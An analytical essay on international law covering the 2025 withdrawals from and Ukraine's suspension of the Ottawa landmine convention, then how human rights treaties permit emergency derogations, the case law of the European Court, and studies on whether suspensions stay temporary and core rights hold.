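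The larger departure was from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania sent notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to the *Final report* (2025) of that year's meeting of the parties. None of the five was at war when its six-month notice period ended, so the withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 162 remaining members.

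All five cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (UN News, 2025). Russia has never joined the convention and has used mines on a large scale. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines after withdrawing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) reports that at least 22 other parties, the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed deep concern about the withdrawals. But the parties treated the withdrawals as lawful. At their December 2025 meeting, they noted "with regret" that the five states had exercised their national sovereignty under Article 20. They also recorded the five states' promises to respect humanitarian law and continue supporting mine clearance.

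### Ukraine's suspension

On 29 June 2025 Ukraine's foreign ministry defended a decision to leave the Ottawa Convention, which Ukraine had joined in 2006. The ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had given it an "asymmetric advantage", that nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine joined, and that the convention now restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself (quoted in Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025).

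A notice of withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended, which is probably why Ukraine's parliament voted in July for a suspension. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* reports that 299 of the 334 members present supported it and that no party objected. Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* says the suspension is to last until Russia's aggression has completely stopped. Ukraine would therefore be free of the convention for almost exactly the period in which Article 20 forbids it to leave.

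On 18 July, Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. The one-sentence notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), invokes the Vienna Convention in general terms, gives no reasons and dates the suspension from 17 July. The Ukrainian law specifically relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the plea of changed circumstances, as Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) points out. Ukraine could not plead breach, because Russia had no obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty.

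The plea of changed circumstances is weak. The parties foresaw war, since they wrote a clause about it, although few people in 2006 expected Russia to invade the whole of Ukraine. Ukraine also knew when it joined that Russia was outside the convention and had one of the world's largest stocks of mines. For the plea to succeed, the change must also transform the obligation itself. Ukraine's obligation not to lay mines is the same as before, although it may be far more burdensome to keep. Hungary's plea in the Danube case met a similar difficulty.

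Belgium, Austria and Switzerland sent the UN formal objections to Ukraine's notice on 17 October 2025, and Norway followed on 20 October. They probably timed their objections to meet the Vienna Convention's three-month deadline, since the UN had circulated the notice on 21 July. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine, and Colombia objected in December. Most of these governments support Ukraine against Russia, so they had little to gain politically from the dispute.

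On 5 December 2025, the parties affirmed that the convention does not allow a state to suspend its operation or its obligations. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine's suspension not allowed under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* describes the negotiations as challenging. The parties insisted that Ukraine was still a member and called on it, "as a State Party", to engage in a dialogue with them, but they imposed no penalty. The five departing states attended as members because their notice periods had not yet ended. Ukraine did not attend.

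The decision does not seem to have changed what Ukraine does. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) cited several sources indicating that Ukrainian forces had been using mines since 2024 and that people in Ukraine were now making them, though the scale was unclear. Ukraine had also not submitted its annual report to the other parties. The parties' next meeting opened in Geneva on 30 November 2026. That day, the International Committee of the Red Cross said in *Any use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances* (2026) that such use must be condemned.

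### Is the bar worth having?

The bar on leaving during a war did what its drafters could reasonably expect of a legal rule. Ukraine is still a party. Because the parties rejected its suspension of the treaty, its duties will not depend on its own judgement of when Russian aggression has completely stopped. After the war it will have to destroy any mines it has left and clear its land, and it can draw on the help that members give one another. Global Rift puts the possibly contaminated area at about 132,000 square kilometres, almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory. Even at the meeting that Ukraine missed, the other parties welcomed its updated plan for clearing mined areas.

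The bar on leaving during a war did not secure compliance, but it is not to blame for all of the non-compliance. Ukraine missed its deadline for destroying its mine stockpile in June 2010, long before the war. The first serious allegation that it had used banned mines dates from 2022, and the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine in late 2024. Throughout, Ukraine fully accepted that it was bound. The convention has no strong means of enforcement, and criticism in a conference report will do little to deter a government that fears losing a war.

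Barring withdrawal during a war may also lead states to leave early. Suppose Tavia sees a one-in-ten chance that Kellan will invade in the next few years and wants mines only if that happens. If Tavia can leave quickly at any time, it can stay in the treaty and decide when the danger comes. If it can't leave during a war, it must leave now or accept that it may have to fight without mines. The treaty could then lose a member that would probably have stayed for good.

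The five withdrawals fit this logic, but they don't prove it. The governments cited Russia, not Article 20, as their reason. They would have had grounds to leave early under any clause with six months' notice, because an invasion can come faster than that and factories need time to produce mines. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, which opposes the withdrawals, argues that the main motive was to signal that these countries would do whatever it takes to deter an attack, and such a signal is useful only before a war. The inference is also weaker because Norway, which borders Russia too, has stayed in the convention. Lebanon joined during a conflict on its own territory, according to *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Matúšů, 2026).

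The bar also raises a question of fairness because it treats an invaded country and its invader alike. An aggressor outside the treaty can keep its victim bound by attacking it. If Russia had attacked Estonia in the autumn of 2025, Estonia would have remained bound despite having given notice of withdrawal. The country that was under attack acted unlawfully by claiming a temporary release, although five countries that had not been invaded left lawfully and permanently.

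Defenders of the bar reply that a ban on a weapon is little use if it ends when war begins. Few governments lay minefields in peacetime, so a landmine treaty that lapsed on the first day of fighting would mainly restrict production and storage. Gilles Carbonnier, the Red Cross's vice-president, told the parties in December 2025 that such treaties are "precisely meant to make a difference and protect people in wartime" (Carbonnier (2025), in *High-level Statement*). Norwegian People's Aid warned that accepting Ukraine's suspension would have opened a "back door" for other governments when civilians most need protection.

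This reply is convincing as far as civilians are concerned. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% of them were civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). A defending army lays most of its mines on its own country's land, where local farmers will later walk. Russia's conduct does not make those farmers any safer, so the promise not to endanger them is non-reciprocal, like the duty to treat prisoners decently.

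But mines also slow attacking soldiers, so Ukraine's complaint about an asymmetric advantage is partly the ordinary complaint of a state that has disarmed while its rival has not. Carbonnier answers that the harm to civilians vastly outweighs the mines' limited military value, but the governments of six states bordering Russia have concluded otherwise. A ban on wartime withdrawal can stop these states from changing their legal position once fighting starts, but it depends on their having accepted, before the war, that they could defend themselves without mines.

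## How does human rights law allow suspension and still protect a core?

The Ottawa Convention gave Ukraine no lawful way to relax its duties during the war. The diplomats who wrote the main human rights treaties expected wars and uprisings, so they included a derogation clause, which lets governments suspend some duties in an emergency but lists a few rights that always stay in force. In the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which states cannot leave without the consent of every other party, this clause is Article 4. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 has a similar clause, Article 15, and a court that reviews how governments use it.

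### The six conditions in Article 4

A state may derogate only in a public emergency "which threatens the life of the nation". The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains that not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies. Even a war justifies derogation only to the extent that it threatens the nation's life, so a country with a few hundred soldiers in a distant coalition could hardly qualify. The United Nations Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) gives a fuller definition. The danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory, and it must threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone are not enough. According to the American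 Association for the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles*, the text came out of a meeting of 31 experts in international law in Italy in 1984. The principles do not bind states, but the Committee refers to them in its comment.

The government must also officially proclaim the emergency in the way its constitution and laws require. People then know that their government is claiming unusual powers, and parliament and the courts have a specific decision to examine.

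The third condition is that measures go no further than the situation strictly requires in how long they last, where they apply and which rights they affect. A government must justify both the derogation and each measure it takes under it. Suppose Tavia derogates from freedom of movement after an armed group seizes its oil terminal. The seizure may justify a derogation for the coastal district, but Tavia must still show that it needs this particular curfew at these particular hours. It could not use the derogation to stop a journalist in the capital from travelling. According to the Committee, the need to justify each measure means that no right ever lapses completely, even after a valid derogation.

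A government must also use its ordinary powers before suspending rights. The Covenant lets states restrict some rights in normal times, for instance by banning a march that endangers public safety. The Committee thinks such restrictions on movement and assembly are generally sufficient in a natural disaster, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident.

Fourth, the measures must be consistent with the state's other international obligations. A state at war therefore cannot use Article 4 to escape the Geneva Conventions. It also cannot easily set aside children's rights, because almost every party to the Covenant has also ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which has no derogation clause. The European Convention contains the same condition. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* records that the court found in *Aydın Sefa Akay v. Türkiye* (2024) that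 Turkey's emergency measures conflicted with its obligations on diplomatic immunity.

Fifth, the measures may not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. Nationality is not on this list, so a government that interned enemy citizens in wartime would not automatically break this condition, though it would still have to show that it needed to intern them. The Committee reads the protection more broadly than the list, and holds that some elements of the right to equal treatment apply in all circumstances.

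Finally, the state must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has set aside and why. It must notify them again when the derogation ends. These notices mainly help the other parties and the Committee check what the government is doing. Unlike a notice of withdrawal, a notice of derogation doesn't give other states time to prepare, because the derogation takes effect without a waiting period. By 2001 many governments had sent only brief notices or none, and the Committee sometimes learned of an emergency by chance while examining a state's regular report. The Siracusa experts proposed that a state that fails to give proper notice might lose the defence that derogation provides.

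### The rights that stay in force

Both treaties list rights that a state may not suspend in any emergency.

| Protection | ICCPR | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Right to life | Listed | Listed, except for deaths from lawful acts of war |
| Freedom from torture and from inhuman or degrading treatment | Listed, with a ban on medical or scientific experiments without consent | Listed |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Listed | Listed |
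| No punishment under retroactive criminal laws | Listed | Listed |
| No imprisonment for being unable to fulfil a contract | Listed | Not listed |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Listed | Not listed |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Listed | Not listed |
| Abolition of the death penalty | For states that joined the Second Optional Protocol | For states that joined Protocol 6 or 13 |
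| No second trial for the same offence | Not listed | For states that joined Protocol 7 |

The Human Rights Committee gives two reasons why the Covenant bars states from suspending certain rights, even in an emergency. Some of these rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture, reflect *peremptory norms*, rules so basic that states cannot set them aside even by agreement. Others are protected because a state would never need to suspend them, even to repel an invasion. The Committee's examples are freedom of belief and the ban on imprisoning people because they cannot fulfil a contract.

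Article 18 already lets a government limit religious practice to protect public safety, order or health, so it does not need a derogation to close a crowded temple during an epidemic. A non-derogable right is therefore not always absolute. It keeps its peacetime exceptions, and an emergency adds no new ones. The European right to life is unusual because Article 15 adds an exception for lawful acts of war.

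The two reasons differ in how much they restrict governments. A promise not to jail debtors barely restricts a government in a crisis, because it would gain nothing from breaking the promise. A government facing a bombing campaign may sincerely believe that torture would save lives, so the ban on torture has to apply even when a government claims that torture is necessary. The United Nations Economic and Social Council's text rules out suspending these rights even for the "asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation". The ban on torture shows that the drafters also protected rights a government might want to suspend.

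### Protecting more than the list

The Covenant's list of rights that states may never suspend omits the right to a fair trial and the right not to be arbitrarily detained. Governments most often want to set these rights aside in an emergency, so that they can lock up suspects without proving a crime. General Comment 29 restores much of this protection through three arguments.

One argument is that general international law binds states whatever the Covenant allows. On this ground the Committee says that no emergency can justify hostage-taking, abduction, secret detention or inhumane treatment of prisoners. A second argument, based on international criminal law, is that a government cannot defend an act as a lawful derogation if its officials could be prosecuted for that act as a crime against humanity, such as driving a population from its homes.

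The third argument is that the listed rights need certain procedures to be effective. A ban on torture gives a prisoner little protection if nobody outside the prison knows where he is. The Committee therefore holds that a detainee must always be able to ask a court to decide without delay whether the detention is lawful. Similarly, a trial that could end in a death sentence must meet all the Covenant's fair-trial guarantees, because an execution after an unfair trial would violate the right to life.

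The Siracusa Principles had already turned this idea into practical rules in 1984. The authorities should record every arrest and place of detention, and hold nobody indefinitely. No detainee should go more than a few days, with three to seven suggested, without contact with family, a friend or a lawyer. An independent tribunal should periodically review the case of anyone held without charge.

One objection is that the drafters wrote a list and left fair trials off it. Adding them by interpretation comes close to amending the treaty, and neither General Comment 29 nor the Siracusa Principles is binding. The best reply is the argument from procedures, since it protects only the rights the drafters did list. The Committee's claim that minority rights include "elements" which states must always respect is much vaguer, and a government would find it hard to know in advance what it prohibits.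 The Committee does allow a state to adjust how its courts work during an emergency, so long as people can still obtain an effective remedy.

### How the European Court reviews a derogation

Article 15 of the European Convention comes from an early UN draft of what became Article 4. Unlike Article 4, it does not expressly require a proclamation or prohibit discrimination, and it protects fewer rights from suspension. Its great advantage is that people can bring complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind governments. Until 1998, the European Commission of Human Rights examined complaints first.

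The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that the Court first asks whether the government's conduct breached an ordinary right. If so, it asks whether there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation, and then whether the situation strictly required the measure. On the last two questions it allows governments a *margin of appreciation*, or some latitude to judge for themselves, because they, unlike international judges, are in daily contact with the crisis.

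**Lawless v. Ireland (1961).** The European Court of Human Rights' first case concerned the Irish Republican Army's campaign along the border with Northern Ireland. The Irish authorities arrested G. R. Lawless in July 1957 and held him for five months without bringing him before a judge. Ireland argued that the Convention allowed this kind of preventive detention. The Court disagreed, so the detention was unlawful unless Ireland's derogation covered it. According to Law and Pluralism's *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)*, the Court defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". It found that such an emergency existed and that the detention was strictly required, after considering whether ordinary laws would have met the danger and what safeguards detainees had. *Lawless v Ireland (No 3)* notes that Lawless could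 have gone free by undertaking to obey the law, but chose to fight the case. In a separate opinion, also titled *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)*, Judge Maridakis (1961) argued that nobody can expect a state in a life-and-death struggle to do without special measures.

**The Greek case (1969).** Army colonels seized power in Greece in 1967 and derogated, citing a danger of Communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained. The Commission required an actual or imminent danger that threatened the organised life of the whole nation and for which ordinary restrictions were plainly inadequate. It found that the evidence did not show such a danger. It also faulted Greece for reporting some measures four months late and failing to supply all the relevant texts. In December 1969 Greece announced that it was leaving the Convention, and rejoined only after the junta fell in 1974.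 Real review of derogations can apparently lead a determined government to leave a treaty that allows withdrawal.

In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), Ireland complained about Britain's internment of suspects in Northern Ireland and its treatment of prisoners. Both governments agreed that there was an emergency, and the Court accepted that detention without trial was within Britain's discretion. It judged the policy by the conditions at the time rather than with hindsight, and gave weight to Britain's gradual softening of its measures. But the Court also found that five interrogation techniques, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading, though it did not call them torture. The derogation could not excuse them because states cannot derogate from the ban on such treatment, however serious the emergency.

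Turkey had derogated from the right to liberty because of its conflict with the Kurdish militant group PKK. Police held Aksoy, a suspected PKK member, for at least 14 days without bringing him before a judge. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the Court accepted that there was an emergency but found the detention exceptionally long and the safeguards too weak (Refworld's *Aksoy v. Turkey*). Three years earlier, in *Brannigan and McBride*, it had let Britain hold terrorist suspects for up to seven days without a judge, partly because they could see a lawyer and challenge their detention in court. In Aksoy's case, the Court also found that Turkish officers had tortured him. He was healthy when they detained him, and their treatment paralysed both his arms for some time (Global Health Rights' *Aksoy v. Turkey*). His case illustrates why the Human Rights Committee wanted to protect access to a court,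 since a judge who saw him on the second or third day might have noticed or stopped the torture.

### Britain's detention of foreign suspects

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government believed that people linked to al-Qaeda were planning to attack Britain. Some of its suspects were foreigners whom it wanted to deport but could not, because the European Convention on Human Rights' ban on torture also prohibits sending a person to a country where he faces a real risk of it. The government also could not keep them in prison, because the right to liberty allows detention for deportation only while the government is actively trying to deport the person.

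Britain could not derogate from the ban on torture, so it derogated from the right to liberty. Parliament passed the law in two weeks, and it took effect on 4 December 2001. The law let the home secretary detain, without criminal charge or a fixed term, any foreigner he suspected of international terrorism and believed to be a risk to national security. A special tribunal could cancel the decision, and detainees were free to leave for any country that would take them. The government used the power on 16 people, 11 of whom later applied to the European Court of Human Rights. The court's judgment in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) recounts the dispute.

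The special tribunal, the Court of Appeal and eight of the nine judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Hope acknowledged that no specific attack seemed imminent, but reasoned that the threat was itself an emergency, though of a lesser kind than an actual attack would bring. Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He believed that terrorists might kill many people, but he did not believe they could destroy the country's institutions or its existence as a civil community, and he thought laws like this one were the greater danger to the life of the nation.

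The Strasbourg judges agreed with the majority. The detainees pointed out that no other European state had derogated because of al-Qaeda. The Court found this striking but held that each government must assess the danger to its own people. It said a government need not "wait for disaster to strike", and noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had since shown the danger to be real. It also did not require an emergency to be temporary, although the Human Rights Committee says that derogations must be. The Siracusa Principles are stricter than the Court about timing too, and rule out measures based on a mere "apprehension of potential danger".

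The government lost on whether the detention scheme was needed. In December 2004 the majority in the House of Lords rejected it for three reasons. The scheme did not cover British suspects, although evidence suggested that more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan. It let suspected terrorists leave the country and continue their work from abroad, and two did leave, one for Morocco and one for France. Its wording was also broad enough to cover people connected with groups that had nothing to do with the declared emergency.

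Lord Bingham saw the unequal treatment of British and foreign suspects as evidence that detention was not strictly required, rather than as a reason to lock up more people. The authorities were presumably watching the British suspects in other ways, and when the tribunal released one of the foreigners on bail, it made him wear an electronic tag, stay at home and give up his phone and computer. If such controls were enough for a British suspect, it was hard to see why a foreign suspect who was no more dangerous had to be in a high-security prison. The Lords also held that the scheme breached the Convention's separate ban on discrimination, from which Britain had not derogated.

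The British government asked the Strasbourg court to overrule Britain's own judges, which governments rarely do. It argued that it could deal with the greatest threat first, and that detaining British Muslims might help extremists to recruit. The first argument had worked in 1978, when the Court accepted that Britain had at first interned only suspected republicans in Northern Ireland. This time, a British tribunal had seen the secret evidence and was not convinced that foreigners were the more serious danger. The government also offered no evidence that British Muslims would react worse if it detained citizens than if it detained foreigners. The Court found the measure disproportionate because it discriminated between foreigners and citizens without justification, and ruled for nine of the eleven detainees. The two who had left Britain early lost because the authorities had still been looking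 into deporting them while they were held.

The Lords could declare the law incompatible with the Convention but could not free anyone. Most of the detainees stayed in custody until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which applied to citizens and foreigners alike. By then, some had been detained for more than three years under a derogation that was never valid.

### Why judges defer more on the emergency than on the measure

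The European Court of Human Rights says governments have wide latitude on both questions, but it has rarely rejected a claim of emergency, while governments lose much more often on particular measures. Besides the Greek case, the Court's guide gives one example of a rejected claim, from Armenia, where the government declared an emergency over protests after an election. In 2021 the Court ruled that Armenia had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation, so it did not need to ask whether the government's measures were necessary.

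There are good reasons for this difference. Whether terrorists are about to attack is a prediction, often based on secret intelligence, and people may die if a judge wrongly dismisses the danger. Judging a measure often takes less inside knowledge. For example, a judge can see without secret intelligence that a law confined to foreigners cannot stop a British bomber. A court that rejects one measure also leaves the government free to try another, whereas a finding that there is no emergency removes every emergency power.

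The Court counts a country's judges among the national authorities to which it defers. In the British case, it said it would depart from the Lords' conclusions only if the Lords had misapplied the Convention or been manifestly unreasonable. This deference helped the government show that there was an emergency, which the Lords had accepted, but made it harder to defend the detentions, which they had ruled against. Without the Lords' ruling, the Court might have given the government more benefit of the doubt about its reasons for singling out foreigners.

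If the Court defers to a government on whether an emergency exists, the government could use its emergency powers for something else. The Court guards against this by comparing each measure with the reasons in the government's notice. France declared an emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015 and told the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, that it wanted to prevent more attacks. It then used its new powers to confine activists to their homes during that year's climate summit in Paris, because it expected violent protests. In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the Court accepted the emergency but ruled for one of the two applicants because France had not shown that confining him had anything to do with fighting terrorism (European Court of Human Rights, 2025).

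By contrast, the World Trade Organization panel that ruled on Russia's transit restrictions in 2019 reviewed whether an emergency existed more strictly than whether the measures were necessary. This was largely because the trade clause lets the state judge for itself what is necessary, while Article 15 does not.

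## Do emergency suspensions stay temporary, and does the core hold?

The European Court can reject a government's emergency measures, but its rulings usually come years later and cover only one region. Elsewhere, a derogation clause depends mainly on what governments announce. Defenders of these clauses argue that public notice keeps an emergency limited, because people know which rights their government has suspended and can object if the suspension expands or lasts too long. The law professor Oren Gross argues that exceptions tend to become normal, as governments renew their emergency powers or write them into ordinary law.

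### Most governments do not notify

Governments leave many emergencies unreported, and publicity cannot limit those. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) collected derogations from the ICCPR and from the European and American human rights conventions. It counted 1,193 country-years (one country in one year) of emergency between 1977 and 2007 in states that had joined at least one of these treaties. A derogation was in force in only about a fifth of those country-years. In the pandemic, more than 100 countries declared emergencies, but only 23 derogated from the ICCPR between January 2020 and June 2021, according to *Pandemic Pass?* (2024).

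Hafner-Burton and her colleagues studied which governments derogate. They used logistic regression, which estimates how a country's features change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and controlled for political violence, population, income and other factors. The odds of having a derogation in force were about 2.5 times as high for stable democracies, and roughly twice as high for countries whose courts could rule on the executive's actions. Aid from and trade with the United States and the European Union made no measurable difference, nor did the number of human rights treaties a country had joined.

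They argue that governments derogate to gain time with voters and judges at home. Suppose Tavia announces that it is suspending freedom of assembly in one province for twelve months because of riots. Voters and judges may tolerate this more readily than an open-ended ban, and they can protest if the police break up meetings in another province or after the twelve months end. A government with no real elections or independent judges gains little from such a notice, which might even draw attention to repression it would rather hide.

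The contents of the notices fit this account. Overall, about 86% gave an expected duration, and the share was about 30 percentage points higher in countries whose courts could review the executive than in those whose courts could not. But the evidence about motives is indirect, and the data on courts show only whether such a court exists, not whether its judges dare to rule against the government.

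Some governments also have legal reasons not to derogate formally. In *Human Rights in Times of Emergency*, a report for the International Law Association, Binder, Cerna and colleagues (2025) point out that human rights bodies often take a crisis into account even when a state has not derogated. A government can thus get some of the same leeway without sending a notice. Russia neither declared an emergency nor derogated over the second Chechen war, probably because it did not want to admit that it was fighting an armed conflict to which humanitarian law applied. India did not derogate in March 2020, when it locked down the whole country on four hours' notice. Its constitution allows a national emergency only for war, external aggression or armed rebellion.

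### When the derogation ends and the powers stay

Very long derogations are concentrated in a few countries. Of the 33 states that Hafner-Burton and colleagues found to have derogated by 2008, 13 had done so in no more than two years in total. Nine others, led by Britain with 28 years and Peru with 21, accounted for almost two-thirds of country-years of derogation. The count leaves out notices under the American Convention before 2001, so it probably understates Latin America's share. Still, judging derogation by its best-known cases overstates how long it usually lasts.

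An emergency with a short time limit can still last a long time if the government keeps renewing it. Peru's constitution allows an emergency to last 60 days, after which the government must declare it again. From 1983 to 1992 Peru did so repeatedly, and sent an average of 16.5 notices a year. During the pandemic, the average derogation from the ICCPR with a stated time limit ran for 41 days, but 15 of the 23 states renewed theirs. Guatemala sent 18 notices and Peru sent 17. Renewals can also extend a derogation to more rights. Guatemala began in March 2020 with movement and assembly, and in January 2021 it extended its derogation from the American Convention to freedom of expression and association.

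Hafner-Burton and her colleagues also modelled how long derogations lasted. Stable democracies and countries with strong courts tended to end them quickly when violence was low but kept them for years when it was high. In other countries, the length depended little on violence, which suggests that their governments had other reasons for keeping derogations in place. This gives some support to the view that accountable governments use derogations for real emergencies, although democracy and strong courts did not by themselves predict how long a derogation lasted.

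The following records show what happened to the powers as well as the notices.

| Country | Derogation | Extensions and changes | What passed into ordinary law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Northern Ireland) | 1976–84 and 1988–2001 | Withdrawn, then restored after four years | A permanent terrorism law in 2000 replaced temporary laws dating from 1974 |
| Israel | Since 1991, with no end date | Parliament renews a domestic emergency that dates from 1948 | A 2016 counter-terrorism law made some emergency powers permanent |
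| France | November 2015 to November 2017 | Six extensions | A law of October 2017 kept milder versions of several powers; parliament made them permanent in 2021 |
| Turkey | July 2016 to July 2018 | Seven extensions of three months | About 1,000 permanent amendments to national laws |
| Ukraine | Two eastern regions from 2015; the whole country from February 2022 | Repeated extensions of martial law; a shorter list of suspended rights from 2024 | Derogation tied to martial law |

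Britain restored its derogation in 1988 after the European Court ruled that police were holding terrorism suspects for too long without bringing them before a judge. In 2000 Parliament passed a law that kept the seven-day detention allowed under the derogation but required a judge's approval, so Britain no longer needed to derogate. By 2006 Parliament had raised the maximum to 28 days, four times what the derogation had covered, though the limit returned to 14 days in 2011. The case strongly supports Gross's argument, except that the permanent power required a judge's approval and the emergency power had not.

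France's record is similar. Under its emergency, officials could order house searches without a judge's permission. The law of October 2017 kept such searches for preventing terrorism but required a judge to authorise them. It also let officials restrict where suspects could live and travel, even if they had not been charged with a crime. Although France announced its derogation, renewed it publicly and ended it, as intended, people in France did not get back all the freedom they had in October 2015.

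Turkey's emergency after the failed coup of July 2016 was no longer than France's but did much more lasting damage. Binder and colleagues report that the government issued 32 emergency decrees, dismissed 125,678 people from public service and closed more than 4,000 organisations, including schools, hospitals and media outlets. The state took the organisations' assets without compensation. One early decree let police hold suspects for up to 30 days without judicial review. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found that declaring the emergency appeared to meet European standards but that the government had gone beyond what the Turkish constitution and international law allowed. The government also made about a thousand permanent amendments to the law by or alongside its decrees, which a two-year emergency can hardly require. When the emergency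 ended, parliament passed a law that kept several of the powers for another three years.

Israel has derogated from the right to liberty ever since it joined the ICCPR, citing continuous threats of war, armed attacks and terrorism. It has faced such dangers, but the emergency began in the year the state was founded, so there is no earlier normal period to return to. Critics of derogation see this as the clearest case of a permanent exception. Hafner-Burton and her colleagues suggest that voters and judges accept it because it falls mainly on Palestinians rather than on Israel's own citizens. If so, publicity at home does little to restrain a government when the people who lose their rights cannot vote.

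A government can also reduce a derogation before the crisis is over. In 2022 Ukraine announced that it might impose curfews, restrict travel and seize property, and two years later it shortened the list of rights it was suspending, while the war continued. During its conflict with the PKK, Turkey derogated for ten southeastern provinces in August 1990, lifted the restrictions in several of them early in 1991, and in May 1992 restored all but one of the suspended rights in the rest. The last derogation ended in 2002.

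Officially ending an emergency may also change little in practice. In November 2014 Nigeria's House of Representatives refused to extend the emergency the government had declared against the armed group Boko Haram. According to an American government report that Binder and her colleagues quote, the refusal had little or no effect on day-to-day operations in the three states it covered.

### Do the protected rights survive?

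Turkish police tortured Aksoy during a derogation from the right to liberty, although the ban on torture remained in force. Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, tested whether such cases form a pattern. He compared respect for particular rights, and for rights overall, during and outside notified derogations from 1981 to 2008. During derogations, violations of both derogable and non-derogable rights increased in autocracies, and violations of some rights of each kind increased in regimes between autocracy and democracy. He found no statistically significant change in democracies. He concluded that the ICCPR fails to protect non-derogable rights where people most need that protection.

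The result for democracies is reassuring, but it may partly reflect how hard it is for national ratings to capture small abuses. Britain's unlawful detention of foreign suspects after September 2001, for example, affected only 16 people, too few to change most ratings of a country of 59 million. A finding of no significant change therefore rules out a general collapse of rights but not serious abuse of a small group, which is what a derogation in a democracy often threatens.

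Richards and Clay (2012), in *An Umbrella With Holes*, studied declared emergencies whether or not governments had given notice of them. They examined seven rights in 195 countries from 1996 to 2004, and called the protection that non-derogable status gave during emergencies "anemic, at best". Some of these countries had never joined the ICCPR, so the weak protection cannot be attributed entirely to the treaty. But the two studies reached similar results using different sets of emergencies, which makes it less likely that either result is due to the particular sample used.

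The pandemic offered a new test because so many governments faced the same danger at once. *Pandemic Pass?* compares countries with and without a derogation in force, across 139 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. They differed most clearly in whether they set proper time limits on their emergency measures. The chance of doing so was 86 to 89% for a typical country with a derogation and about 66% for one without. Countries with derogations were also 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to avoid discriminatory measures altogether. There was an estimated 82% probability that this second difference was real, and it had disappeared by June 2021.

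The study found no measurable difference in violations of non-derogable rights between states that derogated and states that did not. Its abstract says that derogating states did not violate these rights, but its estimates do not support that. Abusive enforcement was, if anything, somewhat worse in countries that had derogated. The paper suggests that this is because ministers and diplomats write the notices, while police officers who may never have heard of the ICCPR enforce the curfews. That is plausible, though the data do not test it. If it is right, governments need to teach police which rights a treaty protects, through training and orders, because a letter to the UN will not do this by itself.

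### Would it have been worse without a notice?

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because countries that notify differ from countries that do not. Suppose riots break out in two countries, Tavia and Kellan. Tavia has independent judges and sends a notice. Kellan has no independent judges and sends no notice because it wants to avoid publicity. Investigators later find that police tortured ten prisoners in Tavia and 200 in Kellan. This difference doesn't show that the notice prevented torture, because Tavia's judges would probably have restrained the police without it.

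The bias can also make derogation look more harmful than it was. Governments may be more likely to derogate in severe crises, which bring more abuses whether or not a government derogates. A derogation notice may also attract investigators, who then uncover abuses that would have stayed hidden if the government had not filed one.

In the older data, accountable governments were more likely to notify, so a raw comparison probably makes derogation look more beneficial than it is. Comstock, Heiss and Chaudhry (2024), in *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found a different pattern during the pandemic, when the odds of derogating were nearly four times as high in countries at high risk of democratic backsliding, meaning a deliberate weakening of checks on the government. High-risk countries that derogated were almost certain to avoid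 discriminatory measures, while those that did not had about an even chance of avoiding them. But every high-risk country that derogated was in Central or South America, so the comparison is largely between that region and countries elsewhere, such as India. The region's politics or human rights system might explain the difference.

Their backsliding index is also built from rights violations during the pandemic, so countries with high scores would be expected to have violated more rights. The advantage in time limits may also be less impressive than it looks. Comstock and colleagues credit it to the derogation process, which they say requires governments to specify a limit. But Article 4 of the ICCPR requires a second notice when the derogation ends, not an end date in advance. Governments that give a date anyway may be those that had already planned a short emergency.

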